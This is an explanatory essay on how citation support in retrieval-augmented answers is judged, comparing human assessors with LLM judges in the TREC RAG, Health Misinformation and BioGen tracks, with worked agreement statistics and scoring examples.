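Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation should identify where the information came from. They say a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Abbas and colleagues go further, arguing that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if the model didn't use it to produce the claim, even if the two agree.

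That seems too strong for a reader who opens the source. If the halving trial reports that Drug X halved strokes, it is equally good evidence whether the model read it before or after settling on the figure. People often remember a fact and look up a reference later, which doesn't make the reference worthless. AIS is consistent with this view by design, since its definition requires the source to support the claim and doesn't cover how the model arrived at it.

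Whether the model used the source matters more to readers who never open it and take the citation as a sign that the model consulted it. It also matters to whoever maintains the system. If a hospital corrects a dose in its guidelines, a model that uses them will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old dose and cite the corrected page. Before the correction, every citation would have passed a support check, so only a test of whether the model used the guidelines could have revealed the problem.

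An answer can be false even when the model used its sources and they support what it said. When Abbas and colleagues changed the release date in passages about the first iPhone, the 7-billion-parameter model used those passages and gave the date they supported, June 29, 1967.

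## Human and model judges of support in the TREC RAG Track

Tests of automatic metrics usually treat human labels as correct, but TREC's 2024 RAG Track makes it possible to check the labels too. Trained assessors and a language model judged the same citations, and another person then re-read some of the cases on which they disagreed. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

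### The 2024 evaluation

The organisers took questions from recent Bing search logs and chose ones with no single short answer, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Each system wrote an answer of several sentences and could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. NIST evaluated 45 of the 146 runs it received, taking the two that each group had ranked highest for each task. The assessors completed 36 topics and produced 10,907 labels.

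The LLM judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It received one sentence and one cited passage at a time and returned a label with no explanation. Human assessors judged 22 topics from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label beside each sentence and passage and could keep or change it, which Thakur and colleagues call post-editing. In both conditions, the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first citation of each sentence, because the organisers preferred to spend their budget on more topics.

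### A missing label

"Full support" means that the passage supports everything in the sentence, and "partial support" means that it supports some of it. "No support" means that the passage is "completely irrelevant" and supports no part of the sentence. This last definition combines irrelevance with lack of support, but a passage is often relevant to a sentence without supporting any of it.

Suppose an answer claims that Drug X halves the risk of stroke in people over 65 and cites the specialists' review, which gives no figure. The review is clearly relevant, so an assessor who reads the definition literally can't choose "no support". "Partial support" is also wrong, unless the assessor gives credit for the review's mention of stroke prevention. The labels fit the trial that found a 15 percent fall even less well, because it contradicts the claim, but the assessor must either mark it as irrelevant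 or choose one of the two labels for evidence in the claim's favour.

The 2025 track kept the same definition, although the organisers' example conflicts with it. Upadhyay and colleagues label the sentence about COVID-19 and sport "no support", even though the passage it cites has the top relevance grade.

GPT-4o's instructions in 2024 left out the condition about irrelevance. The instructions were to choose "no support" if the citation supported no part of the statement, and to try putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement, as in the AIS test. The assessors' written definition of "no support" was therefore narrower, but they used the label nearly twice as often as the model did, so they probably didn't take "completely irrelevant" literally.

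### Weighted precision and recall

The track scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *Weighted precision* divides the total score by the number of citations judged, and *weighted recall* divides it by the number of sentences.

Thakur and colleagues use a three-sentence answer. The passage cited for the first sentence partially supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation.

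weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Since the judges read only one citation per sentence, weighted precision and recall are the same for any answer that cites something after every sentence. They differ when a system leaves sentences uncited. One run with answers written by GPT-4o had a weighted precision of 0.70 but a recall of 0.45, because roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

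Half credit makes some very different answers look equal:

| Answer | First sentence | Second sentence | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Partial (0.5) | Partial (0.5) | 0.5 |
| B | Full (1) | None (0) | 0.5 |

Answer B has one sentence that its source fully supports and one that the reader should ignore until better evidence is found. Answer A has no sentence that the reader can rely on as written. The score also depends heavily on how a judge distinguishes "partial" from "none". If a judge gave "partial support" to every passage that was on topic, an answer whose cited passages were all on topic but supported none of its statements would score 50 percent.

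### How often GPT-4o agreed with the assessors

When the assessors worked from scratch, their label matched GPT-4o's for 56 percent of 6,742 pairs. The assessors labelled 2,338 pairs "no support", while GPT-4o gave that label to only 1,211. The table combines percentages reported by Thakur and colleagues with others calculated from their totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
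|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The totals also give Cohen's kappa, which the paper doesn't report for this comparison. Two judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree with probability 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33.

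GPT-4o's 0.33 is better than the 0.15 of the imaginary judge who accepts anything on topic, but it is still low. The study doesn't measure how often two assessors agree on an ordinary sample of pairs, so it is hard to say how low. If people also reach only 0.33 with each other, GPT-4o did as well as anyone could expect.

GPT-4o gave a higher label than the human assessor for 30.8 percent of pairs and a lower one for 13.2 percent. "Partial support" was its least dependable label. When GPT-4o chose it, the assessor had chosen "no support" 42 percent of the time and "partial support" only 33 percent. The two judges agreed better on whether a passage fully supported its sentence (kappa of 0.47 with the other two labels merged) than on whether it gave any support at all (0.37).

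The size of the gap between people and model therefore depends on how much a partial label is worth:

| Credit for partial support | Assessors' score | GPT-4o's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8% | 46.1% | 5 points |
| 0.5 (the track's rule) | 53.1% | 64.1% | 11 points |
| 1 | 65.3% | 82.0% | 17 points |

These are averages over all the labels, not the official scores of any run. They suggest that an evaluator who uses an LLM judge of this kind should report the share of full support separately, because that share depends least on who is judging.

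The model did much better at ranking systems. Kendall's tau between the two judges' rankings of the 45 runs was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, so at most about a tenth of the pairs of runs changed order. Both judges put the same four runs at the top by weighted precision on the 22 topics judged from scratch. A model that scores every run leniently can still rank systems well, for the same reasons that TREC-4's rankings held up when the assessors changed.

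### What happens when assessors see the model's label

Exact agreement rose to 72 percent on the 14 topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. The published totals give a kappa of about 0.57. The two conditions covered different topics, so easier material may explain some of the rise.

Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion become anchored to it. Under time pressure, they tend to approve it even when it is wrong, which she calls the rubber-stamp effect.

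The TREC labels fit this account only in part. The share of pairs that the assessor labeled "none" and the model labeled "partial" fell from 15.1 percent to about 8.5 percent. But the share that the assessor labeled "none" and the model labeled "full" rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.3 percent. The assessors still overruled the model when they thought it badly wrong, and apparently deferred to it on borderline cases. Deferring may sometimes have been right, since a second opinion can help an assessor notice a line they had missed. Either way, the 72 percent agreement can't show how reliable GPT-4o is, because its labels influenced the assessors' labels.

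Dietz instead proposes that people decide which facts a good answer should contain and that a model check each answer for those facts. This division is harder to apply to judging support, which consists entirely of checking one text against another. People could still decide how much inference a citation may require, and the model could apply that rule.

### Re-judging 537 disagreements

To find out which labels were right when they differed, Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in all. A person who had not done any of the original judging relabelled them from scratch, as did Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta.

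| New judge | Original condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | Post-edited | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Post-edited | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges "can be a reliable alternative for support assessment".

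The kappas understate agreement between judges, because the sample contains only pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor labeled differently. The new judge could therefore agree with at most one of them on any pair. The sample leaves out the easy pairs, on which all three would have agreed. A kappa of −0.03 on this sample does not mean that two people generally agree on support no better than chance.

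On the topics judged from scratch, GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed on 44 percent of pairs. In these disagreements, the independent person matched GPT-4o exactly 51 percent of the time, the assessor 31 percent, and neither 18 percent. GPT-4o's 20-point lead would therefore shrink to about 9 points over all pairs (0.44 × 20). The same calculation gives about 4 points for the post-edited topics.

The independent human judge may also have been more lenient than the NIST assessors. This judge gave "full support" to half of the sample, while the assessors had given "no support" to 47 percent of it. A lenient judge will side with the more lenient of two others, whether or not that one is right. With only one independent judge, the study can't show whether this agreement reflects leniency or accuracy. Llama's strong agreement with GPT-4o is also weak evidence that GPT-4o is right, since two models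 may make the same mistakes.

The examples do show that assessors made some errors. One assessor marked "no support" for an answer's claim that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues found several cases like this, in which the assessor had evidently missed supporting words in the middle or at the end of a passage.

### When a shared theme counted as support

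GPT-4o sometimes mistakenly gave "partial support" to passages that shared a sentence's theme but supported nothing in it. These passages received half credit just for being relevant to the sentence's topic.

Thakur and colleagues don't say how often this happened. The 15.1 percent of pairs that the assessor labelled "none" and GPT-4o labelled "partial" must include most such cases, but they also include assessors' mistakes. For example, the assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift had grown less naive and more discerning about partners. The cited passage said that she was "way less naive", so "partial support" looks right. This group of pairs raised GPT-4o's average score more than any other, adding 7.6 percentage points at half a point per pair.

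The model made other mistakes that a topic-matching judge would also make. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists. It also overlooked details at the end of a sentence and labeled the whole sentence "full support". A citation that supports most of a claim can therefore be counted as supporting all of it.

People confused relevance with support too. One answer said Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The cited passage was the introduction to an article about her boyfriends, and the part shown doesn't mention Styles. GPT-4o correctly chose "no support", but the human assessor chose "full support". Thakur and colleagues suspect that in cases like this the assessor relied on memory instead of the passage. A judge who already knows a claim is true may accept a citation just because the passage is on the right subject.

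### The 2025 track

In 2025, the track replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and compared its judgments with those of NIST assessors on 17 of the new, longer questions. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the correlation between the model's and the assessors' rankings as high, and they call the model a "reliable surrogate" for ranking runs. Their published recall scores for the 55 runs judged by both the model and the assessors give a tau of about 0.84.

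The model again scored the runs higher than the assessors did. Its weighted recall was higher for all 55 runs, but the size of the difference varied. One run went from 0.48 with the assessors to 0.79 with the model and moved from 17th place to 6th, while another rose by only 0.02. The model's score for an individual system can therefore be far off even when tau is 0.84, so a developer who wants to know how one product is doing can't rely on tau.

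The results also show that support and usefulness can differ widely. Assessors scored 20 of the runs on how many essential facts their answers fully included. The run with the highest support score, a weighted precision of 0.84, included the fewest facts, at 6 percent. The run that included the most, at 39 percent, had a weighted precision of only 0.36. The two scores come from partly different sets of questions, but that does not explain such a large contrast. A system can avoid unsupported statements by saying very little, so evaluators need to measure content as well as support.

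Automatic judgments of relevance agreed with the assessors less often than automatic judgments of support did, at least on single passages. The track invited groups to submit relevance grades from their own programs, and the best runs matched the assessors' grade for only 30 to 34 percent of passages. These figures can't be fairly compared with GPT-4o's 56 percent on support, because the relevance scale has five grades and the support scale has three. They also overstate the programs' skill, because some agreement happens by chance. The top run, which used GPT-OSS 120B, had a kappa of 0.21. Another run reached 32 percent agreement with a kappa of zero, which a program could get by giving every passage the same common grade.

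### Newer results from Auto-Judge

TREC Auto-Judge has since made the testing of LLM judges a shared task. It invited teams to score anonymised runs from four TREC 2025 tasks and ranked their judges by tau against the official results. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, July 2026) describes the data and the first baselines.

One baseline was UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses a language model to grade relevance. The researchers used it to grade whole answers, with either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B as the model. On the 2025 RAG Track, its ranking of the runs had a tau of 0.49 or 0.51 with the official ranking by essential facts, depending on the model. A program without a language model, based mainly on shared words and length, reached 0.26. But on a track about judging the trustworthiness of news, the simple program reached 0.53, higher than UMBRELA with either model.

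Farzi and colleagues note that UMBRELA assesses relevance, not whether citations are correct. The official score in the RAGTIME track combines content with support, so they added a second check there of whether each cited document supported its sentence. With Qwen as the relevance judge, tau rose from 0.47 to 0.58. With Llama it stayed at about 0.53, although the scores followed the official ones more closely. The official RAGTIME scores came from another Llama model, so these figures measure agreement between models and don't update the 2024 and 2025 comparisons with human judgments of support. Both baseline models are also much less capable than current ones. TREC planned a full Auto-Judge track for 2026.

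### The dispute over LLM judges

Researchers disagree about whether results like these justify replacing assessors, though most of the argument has been about relevance. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) set out both sides and warned against full automation, arguing mainly that "LLMs are not people" and that a search system ultimately has to satisfy people. In its experiment, however, GPT-3.5's judgments ranked the runs of the 2021 Deep Learning Track much as human judgments did, with a tau of 0.86.

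The defenders point to correlations of this size and to cost. In a 2024 study, Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues found a tau of 0.89 between UMBRELA and human assessors on the retrieval runs of the 2024 RAG Track, and concluded that the tool's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". Paul Thomas and others tested models on results from a commercial search engine and reported that the models' labels were more accurate than those of any outside labelling service, and far cheaper. The pattern extends beyond English. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts studies in which a model's labels differed from people's on single documents. The two sets of labels still gave similar rankings by nDCG, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results.

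In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects to using models to write the answer key because no system can score better than the key. Ian Soboroff works at NIST and helped write Upadhyay's 2024 study, but here he speaks for himself. He argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem because both predict which documents are relevant. "If we believed that a model was a good assessor," he writes, we would simply use it as the search system. If a model writes the answer key, a system that copies the model gets a perfect score, and a system that is better than the model loses points wherever the two differ.

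Soboroff accepts that human judgments also set a ceiling, but thinks it is the right one because search systems are meant to extend what people can do. That argument is less convincing for support. If an assessor overlooks the line that gives Joe Jonas's age, a system that cited it correctly loses the point. Checking support is also a narrower task than finding relevant documents, since the judge is given both the claim and the source. A model could plausibly do this better than the system it is judging, and Soboroff allows that a judge with more knowledge than the systems may be useful. But a judge that missed valid inferences, such as working out George Harrison's age from two dates, would still penalise a system that made them.

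Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined the tau of 0.89. Very weak runs raise the overall figure because they are easy to tell from good ones. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs changed order. Researchers who claim to have built a better system are usually comparing it with top runs like these.

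Part of that drop is unavoidable because another set of human assessors would also have reordered some runs with such similar scores. Assessors had judged only 27 questions, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences. To show that the model is worse than a person at ranking the top runs, they would need to compare it with a second set of human assessors on the same 20 runs.

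Clarke and Dietz's other evidence, which concerns circularity, is stronger. Clarke's team had entered a run in the 2024 track that ordered its results by a language model's relevance judgments, to test the automatic scoring. It came 5th by UMBRELA and 28th by human judgment. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by re-ordering the results in each run by UMBRELA's labels and scoring them with the same labels. Tau between the resulting ranking of runs and the human ranking fell to 0.63 for the best 60 runs and to −0.40 for the best five. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human judgment.

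The re-ordering improved the runs by human judgment, so UMBRELA was a good component for a search system, but it was no longer a good measure of systems that contained it. This problem is difficult to avoid even for teams acting in good faith, because a team may build in a model much like the judge without knowing which judge the evaluation will use.

An intermediate approach, which *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) aims for, is to let models judge the cases they are confident about and send the rest to people. This requires the models' confidence to indicate whether they are right, which it did not in the small models that Yu and colleagues tested.

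### Systems that know how they will be judged

In *Insider Knowledge* (January 2026), Dietz, Li and colleagues extended the test of circularity to cited answers. They built a system that writes reports with citations, and used an automatic judge to check whether each report included a set of key facts and whether its citations supported its sentences. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and judged the reports. The researchers then gave the system increasing knowledge of the evaluation.

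When the system could apply the judge's citation check and drop the sentences that failed, its score for citation support rose by 18 to 20 percent. When it also had the list of key facts, which human assessors had written, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues say they don't regard these scores as real achievements. They compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the system with inside information, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy, so filtering may improve citations somewhat as well as inflating the score.

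Their entries in TREC 2025 suggest how large the inflation can be. On RAGTIME, where the automatic judge's check matched their filter, citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and their methods ended up with almost the same score. On the RAG Track, where people judged support, their methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks used different questions and documents, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 isn't an exact measure of the judge's error.

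In the official RAG Track results, assessors gave what appear to be the same three runs weighted precision of 0.59, 0.70 and 0.81, and GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.75, 0.78 and 0.90. The model's scores were too high, but they put the runs in the same order as the assessors' scores and still differed visibly from run to run. A model judge seems to remain largely useful when developers have not built it into their system.

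Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's instructions and the list of key facts secret, and having teams submit their systems to a platform that runs the evaluation. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the judge, so someone has to compare its labels with human labels before anyone relies on the scores. The same check is needed when a company uses one model both to filter its product's citations and to measure their support rate. People who haven't seen the model's labels could read a random sample of 400 citations and estimate the share with full support to within about 5 percentage points.

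## Medical evaluations that label relevance, support and contradiction separately

The RAG Track gave its assessors no label for a passage on the right subject that offers no evidence. Two medical evaluations at TREC draw finer distinctions. The older one, the Health Misinformation Track, ran from 2019 to 2022 and tested web search on questions such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" A page that recommends ice is relevant, but the organisers count ice as unhelpful, based on a hospital's advice. A search program that ranks the page first may therefore harm people who follow the page's recommendation.

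### Usefulness, stance and credibility

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, describe three separate judgments of each page:

- *Usefulness* has three levels. A very useful page discusses whether the treatment works, while a useful one may only describe other treatments for burns.
- *Supportiveness* records whether the page supports the treatment, advises against it or does neither.
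- *Credibility* is low, good or excellent.

Assessors had to ignore errors when they judged usefulness. The track's *TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track Assessing Guidelines* explain that people who fall for misinformation don't recognise it and so find it useful. The assessors also did not look at the organisers' answer to the question. The organisers then compared each page's stance with that answer and labelled the page correct, incorrect or neutral.

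The track compares a page with a yes-or-no answer, so its supportiveness label doesn't show whether the page supports a model's specific claim, and it can't detect an exaggerated figure. If the question were whether Drug X prevents strokes in older people, the trial that found a 15 percent fall would count as supportive and correct, even though it contradicts a model's claim that the drug halves the risk.

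The organisers combined the labels into an order of preference. Where a cell in this table has two values, very useful pages get the higher one.

| | Excellent credibility | Good | Low or not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 or 11 | 10 or 9 | 8 or 7 |
| Neutral or not judged | 6 or 5 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Incorrect | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A page that isn't useful scores 0, and every incorrect page scores below that. Credibility raises the score of a correct page and lowers the score of an incorrect one, presumably because readers are more likely to follow bad advice from a source they trust. A score that always added points for credibility would reward credible pages even when they were incorrect. Correctness also outweighs credibility, so an anonymous page with the right answer scores higher than a highly credible page with no answer. This scoring works only because the organisers know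 the right answer, which people who check citations often don't.

### The compatibility measure

Clarke and colleagues warn against using these values as gains in nDCG, because they show only which page is better, not by how much. The track instead used *compatibility*, which Clarke, Smucker and Vtyurina proposed in 2020. It measures how closely a system's results match an ideal list. The track used two ideal lists for each question, one of helpful pages (positive values, best first) and one of harmful pages (negative values, worst first). A good system scores high on the helpful list and low on the harmful one.

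The measure takes the top d results of both lists, finds the share they have in common, and repeats this for each depth d:

similarity = Σ p^(d−1) × (pages in both top-d lists) / d

The constant p is below 1, so the top of the list counts most. Compatibility is the system list's score divided by the score that the ideal list gets when compared with itself. If some pages in the ideal list are tied, the measure puts them in whichever order best matches the system's list.

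Suppose that two systems answer the question about ice and burns. All the pages are invented.

| Page | Usefulness | Advice on ice | Credibility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital page | Very useful | Against | Excellent | 12 |
| First-aid page | Useful | None | Good | 3 |
| Forum post | Very useful | For | Low | −1 |
| Clinic magazine | Very useful | For | Excellent | −3 |
| Ice cream recipe | Not useful | (not judged) | (not judged) | 0 |

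System A returns the magazine, the hospital page, the forum post and the first-aid page, in that order. System B returns the hospital page, the first-aid page, the recipe and the magazine.

The ideal helpful list is the hospital page followed by the first-aid page. System A shares no pages with it at depth 1, one of two at depth 2, one of three at depth 3 and two of four at depth 4. With p set to 0.9, System A's similarity to the ideal list is 0 + 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/3 + 0.729 × 2/4 = 1.08. The ideal list scores 2.80 against itself, so System A's helpful compatibility is 1.08/2.80, which is 0.39.

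| | nDCG for usefulness | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| System B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

System A gets a perfect score when results are judged only on usefulness, even though its first result gives the harmful advice to put ice on the burn. System B loses points for returning a recipe, which is irrelevant but harmless.

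### What happened to systems tuned for relevance

In 2021, one team submitted a plain keyword search and the same search with its results re-ordered by mt5, a neural model trained to judge relevance. Re-ordering raised helpful compatibility by half but also raised harmful compatibility by about a quarter. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, lists what appear to be the same two methods on new questions, with a similar result.

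| Run | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: keyword search | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| 2021: re-ordered by relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| 2021: re-ordered by relevance and stance | about 0.298 | about 0.040 |
| 2022: keyword search | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| 2022: re-ordered by relevance | 0.276 | 0.194 |
| 2022: best run | 0.350 | 0.089 |

Better relevance helped on balance, since helpful compatibility rose more than harmful compatibility in both years. But relevance training did not penalise pages for having the wrong answer. The best 2021 runs did avoid such pages, but the team had rewritten each question to fit the organisers' answer, which an ordinary search engine doesn't have. The same team produced the best runs in 2022, this time without access to the answers.

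Some runs returned more incorrect pages than pages that were both useful and correct. According to NIST's *Results* for 2021, one run's top ten contained 18 percent incorrect pages and 14 percent useful, correct ones. A score for usefulness counts both kinds as successes.

### BioGen's four labels

The Health Misinformation Track judged whole pages, so it couldn't show whether a page supports a particular sentence. TREC's biomedical track, BioGen, does test this. Systems answer a health question and cite up to three abstracts from PubMed, the US database of medical research, for each sentence. TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* give assessors four labels for each citation:

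- *Supports*: at least one sentence in the document agrees with the statement.
- *Contradicts*: at least one sentence disagrees with the statement or gives its opposite.
- *Neutral*: the document is "topically relevant" but contains nothing that would confirm or refute the statement.
- *Not relevant*: the document is not relevant to the sentence.

"Neutral" therefore describes a source that is on topic but neither supports nor contradicts the claim, which makes it distinct from "not relevant". For the claim that Drug X halves the risk of stroke, the specialists' review would be neutral and the 15-percent trial would contradict it.

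These labels are hard to apply, even to the guidelines' own examples. The guidelines give the sentence "opioids were the mainstay of perioperative pain control" as an example of support, apparently for the claim that pain medication works after a hip replacement. But doctors' reliance on a drug is weak evidence that it worked, so a strict assessor might well choose "neutral".

The guidelines' example of contradiction depends on where the assessor cuts the sentence. The model's answer says that pain falls consistently "in the first week" after surgery. The guidelines shorten this to a claim that pain falls consistently as patients move more, then treat a rise in pain after the first week as a contradiction. That rise contradicts the shortened claim but not the model's original statement.

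The scheme also has no label for partial support. *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, also requires that no other sentence in a supporting document contradict the claim. A document with evidence on both sides therefore can't be labeled "supports", and "contradicts" doesn't fit it well either.

### Results for 2024 and 2025

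BioGen counts a document as relevant if it supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. In 2024, five teams submitted 30 runs to BioGen on 65 questions. In the run with the highest support rate, 80 percent of citations were marked "supports" and 88 percent of documents were marked relevant.

*A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) contains the judgments for 40 of these questions. At least three clinicians judged each citation, and the majority label was used. Of 8,111 citations, 5,489 (68 percent) supported their sentences. On average, 82 percent of the clinicians judging a citation chose the majority label when it was "supports", compared with 68 percent for "contradicts", 60 percent for "neutral" and 100 percent for "not relevant".

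When two of three people agree, the share is 67 percent, so many neutral verdicts must have received less than two-thirds of the vote. These shares are not corrected for chance agreement, which is more likely on "supports" because it was by far the most common label. Even so, clinicians evidently found it hard to decide that an on-topic abstract contained no evidence.

Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report complete expert judgments for 17 runs. They also had Llama 3.3 judge the same runs. The table shows six of the runs and the average across all 17.

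| Run | Relevant (experts) | Supports (experts) | Contradicts (experts) | Supports (Llama 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 97% | 92% | 3% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 86% | 4% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 70% | 5% | 94% |
| GEHC | 74% | 52% | 1% | 94% |
| Organisers' baseline | 68% | 45% | 6% | 78% |
| Keyword search with Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 29% | 1% | 77% |
| Average of 17 runs | 85% | 63% | 3% | 89% |

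Relevance exceeded support by 22 points on average. The gap was small for the Amsterdam run and 44 points for the keyword run. The keyword run scored higher on relevance than the organisers' baseline, but far fewer of its citations supported their sentences.

Relevance still gives a fair idea of which runs are better. Kendall's tau between the rankings by relevance and by support is 0.75. It falls to 0.58 among the 12 runs with relevance above 80 percent, which include most of the top systems. Part of the agreement is automatic, since every supporting document also counts as relevant.

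Llama 3.3's support rates are much closer to the experts' relevance rates than to the experts' support rates. They differ from the relevance rates by about 5 points on average and exceed the support rates by 26. The model's verdicts also rank the runs by support no better than relevance does, with the same tau of 0.75. A "neutral" label was available, so the scale didn't force the model's high support rates.

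The most likely explanation is that the model accepted many on-topic abstracts as support, though we can't tell from averages which citations it got wrong. In the GEHC run, it accepted more citations than the experts considered relevant, so it must have accepted some they considered irrelevant. Expert mistakes could also explain some of the difference, since assessors in the RAG Track sometimes missed supporting lines. Gupta and colleagues describe the automatic scores as in line with the expert ones and leave a detailed comparison for later, but their published figures are good evidence against using this judge to estimate a support rate.

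### The search for contradicting evidence

Citations rarely contradict the sentence they are attached to, probably because models look for sources that agree with their answers. In 2025, BioGen therefore added a task in which systems receive a sentence from an answer and must find further abstracts that support it and others that contradict it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a participant's paper, describes this as a change from testing whether a system can cite sources to testing whether it can also challenge an answer.

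The experts read 244 abstracts for ten questions and used five labels for this task, adding "partially supporting". The best systems had a precision of 68 percent for supporting abstracts when partial support counted. The best precision for contradicting abstracts was 8 percent. It came from the organisers' baseline, which found at least one contradicting abstract for about 10 percent of sentences.

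Those figures may understate the systems' performance. The sentences came from answers that experts had approved, so many may have had no contradicting abstract to find. The experts also read only part of what the systems returned. Still, a model that can't find contradicting studies can't warn a reader about them, and the usual citation check won't detect the omission.

### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, gives a model a medical question, splits the answer into statements, and uses a language model to check whether the answer's sources support each statement. The program therefore tests support, although the paper's title uses the word "relevant". It checked seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements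 and sources.

A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and an answer passes only if all its statements do. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements and nearly half of answers failed. Across the seven models, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported.

The two rates for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements cluster in some answers, leaving others fully supported. If each statement had an independent 70 percent chance of support, an answer with two statements would be fully supported 49 percent of the time, and one with five statements 17 percent of the time. The study averaged about ten statement-source pairs per answer, so most answers probably had several statements, yet slightly more than half were fully supported. The average over statements doesn't show this clustering, which matters to a patient who reads only one answer.

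An early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), compared the automatic judge, GPT-4, with three doctors. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus 88 percent of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, by members of the team, adds that this was higher than the agreement between individual doctors, and suggests that models could therefore do such checks without expensive experts.

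That comparison favors the model, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one doctor's opinion. Suppose the model and each doctor are independently right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. Two doctors will agree 82 percent of the time. The majority of three doctors will be right 97 percent of the time, so the model will agree with it 88 percent of the time, even though the model is no better than a doctor. Agreement of 88 percent is still useful, but a model somewhat worse than a doctor could also agree with the majority more often than two doctors agree with each other.

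### Newer models and newer audits

The BioGen results suggest that a stronger model doesn't automatically cite better. The run named for GPT-5 had a support rate of 70 percent, compared with 92 percent for a run with a small Llama model. However, the GPT-5 run's answers covered more of the content that experts considered necessary, which created more chances to cite badly. The runs also used different search programs. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

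Other recent work examines whether cited references exist at all. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on a chatbot audit in which the median citation was only 40 percent complete and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. *When fluency outpaces provenance* discusses what appears to be the same audit and cautions that the audit's adversarial prompts make it a poor guide to everyday use. The paper distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The audit's figures mostly concern existence, so they can't be compared with support rates from BioGen or SourceCheckup.

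### Is a separate "on topic, no evidence" label worth the cost?

Detailed labels take a lot of expert time. In 2021, NIST's assessors completed only 35 of the Health Misinformation Track's 50 questions, even though the organisers had limited the pool to the top 20 results. Clarke and colleagues suspect the finer credibility scale was one cause, along with hard-to-read page text and an overly broad definition of usefulness. The next year, they dropped the credibility label and had assessors compare the best pages directly, and the assessors completed 45 questions. BioGen collected three votes on each of 8,111 citations, which required more than 24,000 readings for 40 questions.

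Clinicians' low agreement on the "neutral" label is the strongest objection to using it. The label is also of little use to a reader who only wants to know whether to trust a citation, because neutral and off-topic sources both leave the claim without evidence. The boundary between neutral and off-topic also depends on how broadly an assessor defines the topic. BioGen assessors judge whether a document is relevant to the sentence, so a page about the right drug could be off topic for one sentence and neutral for the next.

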